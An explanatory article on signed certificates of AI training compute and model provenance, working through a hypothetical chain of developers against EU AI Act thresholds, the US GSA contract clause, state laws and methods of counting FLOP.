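# Verifiable and transferable certificates of AI training compute and model provenance

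## What is a certificate of training compute or provenance?

A certificate of training compute or provenance is a signed statement of how much computation was used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, which earlier models it derives from, and what data went into it. It is meant for people who did not observe the training and cannot determine these facts from the finished model, such as a company buying the model, an auditor or a regulator. "Provenance" covers the model's ancestry, its data and the identity of its developer.

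No such certificate exists yet as a standard product. Developers describe their models in documents that outsiders mostly have to take on trust. Researchers have built prototypes that record and sign some facts about restricted kinds of training, and standards bodies have agreed on general formats for signed statements, but nobody has combined these pieces into one document that a buyer could request.

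### The parties

The issuer signs the certificate. The holder has it and can pass it on, normally along with the model. The relying party acts on what the issuer wrote in it. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, uses nearly the same roles for digital credentials. Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Credentials Overview*, give the example of a university degree. The university issues the credential, the graduate holds it, and an employer's computer checks it before the employer decides whether to hire. They call the employer's role the verifier. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, a draft of the underlying standard, note that other specifications use the term relying party. That term suits the buyer of a model better, because the buyer also pays or signs a contract based on the certificate.

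A degree still describes the same person after they change jobs, but a model is a file that its owner can copy, alter and sell, and the original certificate no longer describes the altered version. Transferring the certificate might also transfer legal rights, as with a bill of lading (the shipping document that stands for a cargo), but that is a question for lawyers. It is also less clear who should sign a model certificate than a degree. The signer could be an auditor, the cloud company that rented out the machines, or a chip that signs a report on the software loaded on it. The developer could also sign, but it would then be vouching for its own training figures.

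### What happens in a training run

A language model, like any neural network, consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. To train the model, the developer usually starts the weights at random values and then runs a program that adjusts them in repeated steps. In each step, the program feeds the model a batch of examples, such as passages of text whose next word the model has to predict, and measures the error in the predictions. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. A training run is the whole sequence of steps, and it produces a file of final weights.

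Each training step requires arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, defines training compute as the computational resources used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Large training runs use a number of FLOP with about 25 digits. A single chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 250 years to perform 8×10²⁴, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel. The finished model file doesn't record how many operations were used to train it.

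Someone other than the original developer can continue training a model if they have its weights. They train it on new data, usually for far fewer steps, to improve it in an area such as law or Portuguese. This is called fine-tuning. The party that does it is a modifier, and the model it starts from is the base model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The new model may then get much of its ability from the existing model without containing any of its weights.

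A certificate can contain claims about compute, lineage (the earlier models) and training data. These claims depend on one another. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's account of the EU rules, a distilled model's compute includes the compute used to train the original "teacher" model as well as the distillation itself. A developer could therefore sign an accurate figure for its own small run and still mislead a buyer by leaving out the teacher model.

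### Digests, commitments and signatures

The certificate has to identify one particular model. A name can't do this reliably, because two files can share a name and a vendor can swap one for the other. A certificate can instead use a digest, a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character digest for a file of any size, and changing one bit of the file produces an entirely different digest. Even one further training step therefore gives the model a new digest. Different files with the same digest must exist, because there are more possible files than digests. But as Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) note in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, proving that such pairs exist is trivial and does not amount to knowing one.

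A developer may also want to commit to something it cannot show, such as a licensed archive that it used for training. It can publish a commitment, a digest that fixes the data without revealing it. Balan and colleagues say a commitment must be hiding, so that outsiders learn nothing from it, and binding, so that the developer cannot later "open" it to different data. A bare digest may not be hiding, since anyone who guesses that the developer used a well-known public dataset can hash that dataset and compare. The usual remedy is to mix a secret random number into the data before hashing. A commitment fixes which data the developer is referring to, but it is not evidence that the developer trained on it.

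The digital signature ties the statement to its issuer. The issuer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the text of the certificate, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If somebody changes a digit in the certificate, the check fails, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

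### A specimen certificate

In a hypothetical example, Developer A trains a model from random starting weights using 8×10²⁴ FLOP. Modifier B trains A's model further with 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP, and Modifier C trains B's version further with 1×10²⁴ FLOP. Buyer D buys C's version and receives three certificates with it.

| Field | A's certificate | B's certificate | C's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of the weights | 7c1e…09af | b42d…e310 | 15f8…6ac7 |
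| Issuer | Developer A | Modifier B | Modifier C |
| Claim: compute | 8×10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP added | 1×10²⁴ FLOP added |
| Claim: lineage | No earlier model | A's model | B's model |
| Claim: training data | Web text, licensed books | Court judgments | Customer-service dialogues |
| Counting method | Hardware-based | Hardware-based | Architecture-based |
| Margin of error | ±30% | ±30% | ±30% |
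| Evidence attached | Commitments to training logs and data | Commitment to training logs | None |
| Date | 2 March 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Parent certificate | None | Digest of A's certificate | Digest of B's certificate |

D has to add up the compute column, which totals 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP. None of the three companies used that much compute by itself, but the total is slightly more than 10²⁵, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities". C's certificate alone would have covered about a tenth of the total.

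The digest in the last row lets D confirm that the certificate C hands over as A's is the same document that B built on. If one link in the chain is missing, D's total is only a minimum. European practice already leans towards splitting the record in this way. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models, a modifier who takes on a provider's duties documents only its own modification, as a supplement to the existing documentation.

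The counting method shows D how the issuer reached its figure. A hardware-based count starts from the chips and how heavily the developer used them, while an architecture-based count starts from the model's design and the operations it requires. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reports that the EU guidelines accept either method if the result is accurate within 30%. For A's figure, 30% is 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as B and C used together, so the true total may be above or below 10²⁵ even if all three companies counted in good faith.

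Several of the fields have counterparts in use. The Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has entries for the provider's legal name, the release date, the models from which the developer derived this one, and broad categories of data source. It also has an entry for evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash, but the form marks that entry for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, who see it only on request. Through the form, a company in D's position would learn the parent model's name but would not receive a digest to check the model against.

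Researchers have concentrated on the signing of certificates. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists training claims that a developer could sign and attach to a model's digest: data, code, software environment, training settings, chip type, and the dates and logs of the run. The list does not include the amount of computation. The paper calls such claims "non-transferable", meaning that nobody can take them from one model and present them as a description of another. A certificate is transferable in a different sense, which is that its holder can hand it on together with the model it describes. The paper is a position paper, and its experiments are still to come.

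*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype platform that trains the model itself, takes digests of the data, the base model and the output, and signs the record. Users cannot run their own code on it, which prevents them from doctoring the record from inside but also excludes most real projects. The prototype handles only classification and regression tasks (sorting items into categories, or predicting a number) in one software framework, and its builders do not intend it for production. It also shifts trust from the developer to whoever runs the platform. *Laminator* (2024) describes a hardware-based "proof of training", a signed statement over the digests of the model, its architecture and its training data. AICert, a prototype from the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, comes closer to handling large models, but Aguirre and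 Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, report that it covered only fine-tuning and that no third party had audited it.

### Four questions about any certificate

Suppose D has the three certificates and the weights file. D needs to answer four questions, each with a different kind of check.

1. Who said it? D checks each signature against the public key of the company in question.
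2. Is it about this model? D computes the digest of the file it received and compares it with the one in C's certificate. (If C only lets D use the model over the internet, D has no file to hash.)
3. Is it true? D needs some evidence that A, B and C trained the models as they describe.
4. Who answers if it is not? D needs somebody with a legal duty and the money to pay.

A valid signature answers only the first question, and even then it shows only that someone used A's private key, which a thief could also have done. Sporny and colleagues state that verifying a credential's authenticity does not imply that its claims are true, and they leave the relying party to decide which issuers to trust for which claims.

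Forged certificates and false claims by a real issuer are therefore separate problems. If a fraudster writes a certificate in A's name for a model that A never touched, the signature does not match A's public key and D's software rejects it. But if A uses 8×10²⁴ FLOP and signs for 5×10²⁴, the signature is valid, the digests match, and the chain from A to C is complete. D adds up 7.5×10²⁴ FLOP and, even after allowing the full 30% for error, concludes that the model stays below 10²⁵. Better cryptography on the certificate would not have helped, because every check worked as designed.

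D cannot find out just by repeating the training. Doing so would be expensive, and Aguirre and Millet point out that the same code and data can yield different weights on a second run, so a mismatch would not prove A's claim false. Other ways of testing such claims are at very different stages of development. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reports that outsiders could verify the amount of compute and the provenance of training data today or in the near future, through audits, software records, hardware and protected whistleblowers. It expects sophisticated checks built into chips to take a few years. Mathematical proofs that a developer followed a stated training procedure are further off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes early work to formalise and prototype them.

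A transparency log is a partial remedy that does not depend on detecting the lie at once. It is a list that the operator can add to but nobody can delete from. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard under which issuers enter their signed statements in such a log. Birkholz and colleagues do not claim that this stops a dishonest issuer, but it does stop the issuer from hiding or rewriting the statement later. If an employee of A comes forward with the real training logs, A cannot pretend that it had signed for 8×10²⁴ all along.

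By then D may have deployed the model, and the fourth question is the one that matters. D bought from C, whose own figure of 1×10²⁴ FLOP is correct. The false figure is in a certificate that A signed, and D has no contract with A.

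## Who asks for a model's training compute or origin?

D wants A's figure because it is about to buy a model. Governments also ask for this kind of information. The European Union asks developers how much compute they used and what data they trained on. The US government asks its suppliers which country's companies control a model. A few American states ask for training-data summaries, or impose safety duties on developers of models above a compute threshold. In most cases the developer self-reports, and the compute figure goes to an authority rather than the next buyer.

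### What the EU requires of a provider

The EU's AI Act places these duties on the "provider", the company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A's model, at 8×10²⁴ FLOP, is far above that threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

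Article 53 of the Act requires different documentation for different readers. Under Annex XI, the provider writes technical documentation for the authorities and supplies it when the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, asks. According to the European Commission's published answers to questions about the guidelines, this documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy consumption. Under Annex XII, companies that want to build the model into their own products get a separate document without having to ask. It covers the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, what the companies need to integrate it, and the type, provenance and curation of the training data, but not the training compute.

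The provider must also publish a summary of the content it trained on, the only document in the set that anybody can read. If the provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and no charge, it needs only this summary and a copyright policy, and can skip both sets of documentation. The exemption ends if the model is classed as having "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

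Most models would enter that category through the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption in Article 51. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts and to notify it then if the estimate reaches the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it, including any approximations. The Commission's list of required items does not include training logs or auditors' opinions. A certificate has to refer to a finished file of weights, but the notification can't always do so because it may come before training.

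A provider can accept the compute figure and still argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has the burden of proof. If the Commission agrees and later learns that it relied on substantially incorrect or misleading information, it can reverse its decision.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information from providers, evaluate models, seek corrective measures up to a recall, and impose fines. In its guidelines, it warned companies that have not signed the Code of Practice that they may receive more requests than signatories, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply, and that it will typically want more detail from them about modifications to their models. The Commission has also committed to keeping what it obtains confidential to protect trade secrets, so an investigation of A could find the true figure without D learning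 it. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and where information about old training data is missing, they can state the gap and justify it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most companies that fine-tune someone else's model do not become providers. The Commission regards a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would have been harsher on people who modify large models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the threshold at present and describes it as forward-looking.

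A third of A's 8×10²⁴ FLOP is about 2.7×10²⁴. Modifier B used 1.5×10²⁴, or 19% of A's figure, so B is not a provider. Modifier C used 1×10²⁴, which is below a third whether the "original model" is A's or the version C received from B. It is 12.5% of A's figure and 10.5% of the 9.5×10²⁴ that had gone into B's version. B and C together used 31% of A's figure, which is also below a third.

C's version nevertheless took 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP to make, which is over the Article 51 threshold. On a plain reading of the guidelines, nobody has to calculate this total. A must track compute throughout its model's life, which includes only work done by A or on A's behalf. B and C are not providers, so they have no duty to notify. If D builds C's version into a product, it may be the provider of an AI system, a different role with different duties. The guidelines do not discuss a chain of modifiers.

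Under the Commission's counting rules, a provider that starts from existing weights must include the compute that went into them. A provider in C's position would therefore start its count at 9.5×10²⁴ and reach the right total, but there is no provider in that position, so nobody has to apply the rules.

The result also depends on the contracts between the companies, and may depend on who controls the weights. If A had hired B and C to do the same work on its behalf, all three runs would be part of one model's lifecycle, and A would have had to notify the Commission as soon as it could foresee the total passing 10²⁵. If B had fine-tuned the model through A's online service while A kept the weights, the Commission might well treat A as the one who modified it, though it leaves this to be decided case by case.

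The Commission could still reach C's model. The one-third test is only an indication of a significant change, so one could argue that crossing the Act's threshold for systemic risk is a significant change in systemic risk, which would make C a provider. The Commission can also, on its own initiative, designate a model as having systemic risk. In both cases it would first have to learn the model's total training compute, and no one in this chain has a duty to report it.

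### When the original figure is unknown

All of this assumes that B knows A's figure, which A has no duty to give to B. For a modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

- If the original model is one with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3×10²⁴.
- If it is any other general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3×10²².

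A's model is below 10²⁵ and the Commission has not designated it, so the lower threshold applies. B's 1.5×10²⁴ is 45 times that threshold and C's 1×10²⁴ is 30 times, so both companies become providers.

A's certificate is therefore valuable to B long before a buyer like D appears. With a figure from A that it can rely on, B has no provider duties. Without one, and without enough public information to make its own estimate, B has to document its modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. (B also has little reason to question a figure that is too high, since a larger original raises the one-third line.)

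As a provider, C would have to work out the cumulative compute of its version to know whether it must notify the Commission. It would have to do this only when A has not shared its figure, which is the largest one C needs. If A and B share their numbers, nobody has to add them up.

### Selling to the US government

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the US government's purchasing, has written a contract clause that covers origin and control but not training compute. The clause went through three versions in 2026.

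The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have limited contractors to "American AI Systems", defined as systems "developed and produced in the United States". According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), the draft covered both AI that a contractor supplied to the government and AI that it only used while doing the work. The ban on other AI extended to every component, including open-source model components from abroad, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). A model that an American company fine-tuned from foreign weights would presumably have failed the requirement, and a contractor would have needed to know a model's whole lineage to tell whether it complied.

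After industry objected, GSA published a revision, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on 17 June, with comments open until 3 August. The revision replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of language models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate free of foreign control. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it also allows incidental foreign components, such as open-source parts or published research, if they bring no security or foreign-control risk. Contractors would not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets.

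GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes it as a class deviation, a departure from the agency's own regulations that remains in effect until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. GSA has promised a rulemaking with public comment but has not given a date. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies only if language-model functionality is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it.

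MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes the clause's origin requirements. Contractors must still prefer American systems as far as they can. These are systems built and run in the United States, with safeguards against a foreign government taking control of them or forcing the release of agency data. After due diligence, contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements.

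The evidence a contractor provides can be weak. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor can show that it vetted its subcontractors' ability to handle government data by using attestations, which are the subcontractors' statements about themselves, or existing material such as audits, certifications or documents from FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services. The contractor remains responsible even when it does not control the underlying model, and it may depend on the model's supplier to tell it about foreign modifications.

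Suppose C sells its version to a federal agency. The clause binds C and any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys or operates the system and handles government data in doing so. It doesn't bind A, which trained the model years earlier and never sees the agency's data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this over the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That principle is reasonable for a clause about data security, but for provenance it means that the company that knows the most about the model's origin has no direct obligation to the government.

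Contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements down to "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Models with only their weights published are not exempt. This distinction makes it necessary to prove that the developer trained the model on the published data, which a buyer can't confirm by looking at the files.

### State laws

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover, among other things, the data's sources or owners, its approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it. A company that substantially modifies a system also counts as a developer, and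 fine-tuning is a substantial modification if it materially changes the system's performance. B and C could therefore each have to publish a summary in California for work that the EU's one-third test leaves undocumented. The law doesn't require independent checks of the summaries.

California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. C's version took about a tenth of that, so the law doesn't apply to anyone in the example. When covered developers release such a model, they must publish a report on matters such as its intended uses and, for the largest companies, their assessments of catastrophic risk. Each developer calculates its own compute total and does not have to publish it.

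New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring reports that on 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead its enforcement. Illinois legislators have pursued independent audits. An early proposal, House Bill 3506 of 2025, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year to assess whether they followed their own safety protocols. An auditor could do this without recalculating the training compute.

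### What reaches a later buyer

| Rule | Information on compute or origin | Recipient | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: notification | Compute estimate and method | Commission | Provider's own estimate |
| AI Act: Annex XI documentation | Compute, training process, data | AI Office, on request | Provider's own records |
| AI Act: Annex XII documentation | Data type and provenance | Companies integrating the model | Provider's own account |
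| AI Act: public summary | Training content | Anyone | Provider's own account |
| GSA clause | Foreign modifications, after due diligence | The government | Contractor's due diligence |
| California AB 2013 | Dataset summary | Anyone | Developer's own account |

D can read the public summaries. If A's model is not open-source, D may also be able to get A's Annex XII document, but it describes A's model, not the version D is buying. Neither B nor C has to provide an equivalent under the guidelines' test, so D has no right under EU law to learn that B added court judgments or that C added customer-service dialogues. None of the documents available to D has to include a compute figure or a digest of the weights.

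D's remaining option is to make the certificates a condition of the purchase. C can easily sign for its own 1×10²⁴ FLOP, but for A's figure it depends on whatever B obtained when it took the model from A. B had a good reason to ask for the figure, since it could keep B from becoming a provider, but B had no right to an answer under the guidelines.

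## How is training compute counted?

A had to calculate the 8×10²⁴ FLOP in its certificate, because developers don't normally measure training compute directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found no standardised way of measuring it. Developers and researchers mostly use one of the two methods named in the specimen certificates, architecture-based or hardware-based. Each is a single multiplication, but the result depends on some uncertain inputs and on which activities the developer decides to count.

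### Counting from the architecture

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the training program runs the model forward to make a prediction, then backward to work out how to adjust the weights. The forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, as Sevilla, Heim and colleagues argue in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*. That makes six operations per weight per token:

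**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights. A's model has 10¹¹ parameters, and A trained it on 1.33×10¹³ tokens, so the training compute is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.33×10¹³, or about 8×10²⁴ FLOP.

"Training tokens" means tokens processed, including repeats. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer ran a dataset of 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Counting each token in the dataset only once would give a figure 164 times too low. A commitment to the training data therefore doesn't determine the compute unless the certificate also gives the number of passes.

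The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, so its developer should count only the parameters in use. The formula also leaves out some small items. The counting rules in the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, allow such approximations if together they change the total by less than 5%.

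The research organisation Epoch AI prefers this method when enough information is available, according to *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models. The method also suits D. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so D can count them in the file it received from C and has to trust A only for the number of tokens.

### Counting from the hardware

The second method needs no information about the model:

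**training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation**

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can theoretically perform. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the training run achieved. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. A used 5,000 chips with a peak of 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 50 days, or 4.32 million seconds. At peak speed they would have performed 2.14×10²⁵ operations. At 37.4% utilisation they performed 8×10²⁴.

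A rental invoice can confirm the chips and the days, but not the utilisation. Monitoring software may show a chip as busy 95% of the time while it does arithmetic at a third of its peak speed. A could calculate utilisation by dividing its architecture-based count by the peak total, but then the two methods would agree automatically and neither would check the other. Otherwise A has to assume a value, and published assumptions differ widely. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used 15–35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. That range is for Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the better-known H100 but slower memory and connections. Sevilla and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models, and the Commission assumed 50% in its examples. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates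 for only 22 of the models in its data.

The table shows how A's figure changes when only this assumption varies. The last column adds the 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP that B and C reported.

| Utilisation | Where the value comes from | A's figure (FLOP) | Total after B and C (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Denain and Wu, low end | 3.2×10²⁴ | 5.7×10²⁴ |
| 30% | Sevilla and colleagues | 6.4×10²⁴ | 8.9×10²⁴ |
| 37.4% | A's certificate | 8.0×10²⁴ | 1.05×10²⁵ |
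| 45% | Illustration | 9.6×10²⁴ | 1.21×10²⁵ |
| 50% | Commission's examples | 1.07×10²⁵ | 1.32×10²⁵ |

The total crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at a utilisation of about 35%. A could move C's model across that threshold by changing its assumed utilisation by three percentage points, and the invoice would be consistent with either figure. D can work out from the invoice that A used at most 2.14×10²⁵ FLOP on those chips in that time, but this limit is too high to show whether the model crosses the threshold.

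Peak speed can also mislead because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second in a 16-bit format and 1.513×10¹⁵ in an 8-bit one. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If A had trained in the 8-bit format at the same utilisation, its count would have been 1.2×10²⁵. A certificate that gives the chip type but not the number format therefore leaves the count uncertain by a factor of about 1.5.

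Utilisation also changes during a run. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. The chips spend much of this stage generating the attempts, which uses them less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for this stage in their text and 1–10% in their appendix. If A had spent ten of its 50 days on reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, its count would fall from 8×10²⁴ to 6.6×10²⁴, and the total after B and C would again be below 10²⁵. An accurate hardware count therefore needs a separate utilisation figure for each stage.

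### What goes into the count

The Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. For most general-purpose models, it is the compute that directly contributed to updating the weights. To decide whether a model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission uses a broader "cumulative" figure, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what counts but no complete list, because training methods change quickly.

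| Activity | Does it count towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but it updates the weights, so yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
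| Training separate reward models, which score a model's answers | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

B and D therefore need A to give them different numbers. B seems to need the narrow figure for the one-third test, since A's model is not classed as having systemic risk. D needs the cumulative figure to know whether the finished model crosses 10²⁵.

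The narrow and cumulative figures can differ greatly. Suppose a model of A's size generated 3×10¹³ tokens of synthetic text and A trained on the best tenth. Generation needs only the forward pass, at about two operations per parameter per token, so it would take 6×10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's rule counts all of that compute, including what was used to generate the nine-tenths of the text that A discarded. The narrow figure would stay at 8×10²⁴ while the cumulative figure rose to 1.4×10²⁵, so A's model would cross the threshold before B did any work on it.

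The Commission doesn't mention failed training runs, but it excludes compute that helps a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". If A abandoned a first attempt and started again from random weights, the exclusion would seem to cover that attempt. If A went back to a saved copy from day 20, the first 20 days shaped the final weights and should count, while the later steps it discarded probably should not. The Frontier Model Forum explicitly excludes discarded branches. A developer counting from the hardware has to subtract the excluded days itself, since the invoice covers all of them.

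A count that excludes experiments leaves out most of a developer's spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

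The exclusion that matters most for lineage is the teacher's training compute in distillation. The annex to the Commission's guidelines lists it among the items that a provider need not count, although the law firm's summary cited in an earlier section includes it in the distilled model's total. The compute used to run the teacher and produce the training examples probably does count, under the rule on private synthetic data. So if C had trained a new model to imitate B's version, instead of continuing from B's weights, the 9.5×10²⁴ FLOP used by A and B would not have counted. C could have reported little more than its own 1×10²⁴ FLOP for a model with much of the same ability.

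New York's RAISE Act partly closes this gap. According to *Beyond FLOPs*, a commentary by the corporate lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the act covers models above its FLOP threshold if the compute cost more than $100 million, and models that a developer distils from one of those. They add that California's law on frontier models doesn't address distillation.

Other proposals count compute differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count all of a project's compute, including experiments, except what went into existing open resources or was used only to reduce risks to society. If A's weights were open, B would then report 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP plus its own experiments, compared with 9.5×10²⁴ under the Commission's rules. The broadest definition is in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which counts every computation that could have changed the result, traced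 back recursively until a human made a significant change to the input. It would include the teacher, the teacher's own training and the processing of the data. This definition is the most complete, but few developers could apply it, because they would need records from companies that have no obligation to share them.

### Is FLOP worth certifying?

Regulators chose compute as a rough guide to a model's capability, and the main criticism is that it has become less reliable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff from Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-high. o1-high had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and also spent longer on each answer. It scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. The extra training probably used less than a tenth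 of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though the compute figures are estimates and OpenAI has not confirmed that o1-high was built on GPT-4o. One FLOP of reasoning training apparently improved ability far more than one FLOP of pre-training, but both count equally toward total training compute.

A model's abilities also depend partly on work done outside its own training run. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training compute. After release, a company can make a model more capable without further training by connecting it to a web browser or a coding environment.

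Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add the legal objection that a fixed threshold will cover some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones. They argue that it also rewards developers who stop training just below the threshold, even when more training would have made the model less error-prone. They say more efficient designs make the problem worse, citing examples such as Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as standard designs after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

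The level of the threshold has also drawn complaints. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the former Trump administration adviser made a similar point about an American proposal on 30 November, saying that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models and that the rule would burden smaller developers. This is an argument for a higher threshold, but it doesn't show that compute is the wrong thing to count.

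Supporters of compute thresholds mostly concede that the measure is crude. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" and chose it because it combines model size and amount of training in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Epoch AI and its co-authors point out that developers allocate compute before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and it allows comparisons between companies. The most capable models will probably still come from the developers who spend the most on compute, so a threshold can pick out models for closer testing without predicting how capable each one is. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn want some bright line, because a test with many qualitative parts would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them.

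I find this defence convincing for a first filter, and weaker each year as reasoning training and distillation grow.

 

The objections that compute is a poor measure of danger matter less for a certificate. D needs to know whether a legal duty attaches to 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP, and that figure can be correct even if they are right. The objections about distillation and synthetic data are more serious for D, because two honest issuers who disagree about which compute to count will sign different figures for the same model.

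### What the compute entry has to state

A bare "8×10²⁴ FLOP" tells D very little. For D to use the number, A's entry would have to look more like this:

| Item | A's entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Hardware-based |
| Inputs | 5,000 chips, 50 days, peak of 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP per second in a 16-bit format |
| Utilisation | 37.4%, with an explanation of how A obtained it |
| Compute that updated the weights | 8.0×10²⁴ FLOP |
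| Other compute under the Commission's rules | None (no private synthetic data) |
| Parent models by weights | None |
| Teacher models | None |
| Interval | 5.6 to 10.4×10²⁴ FLOP |

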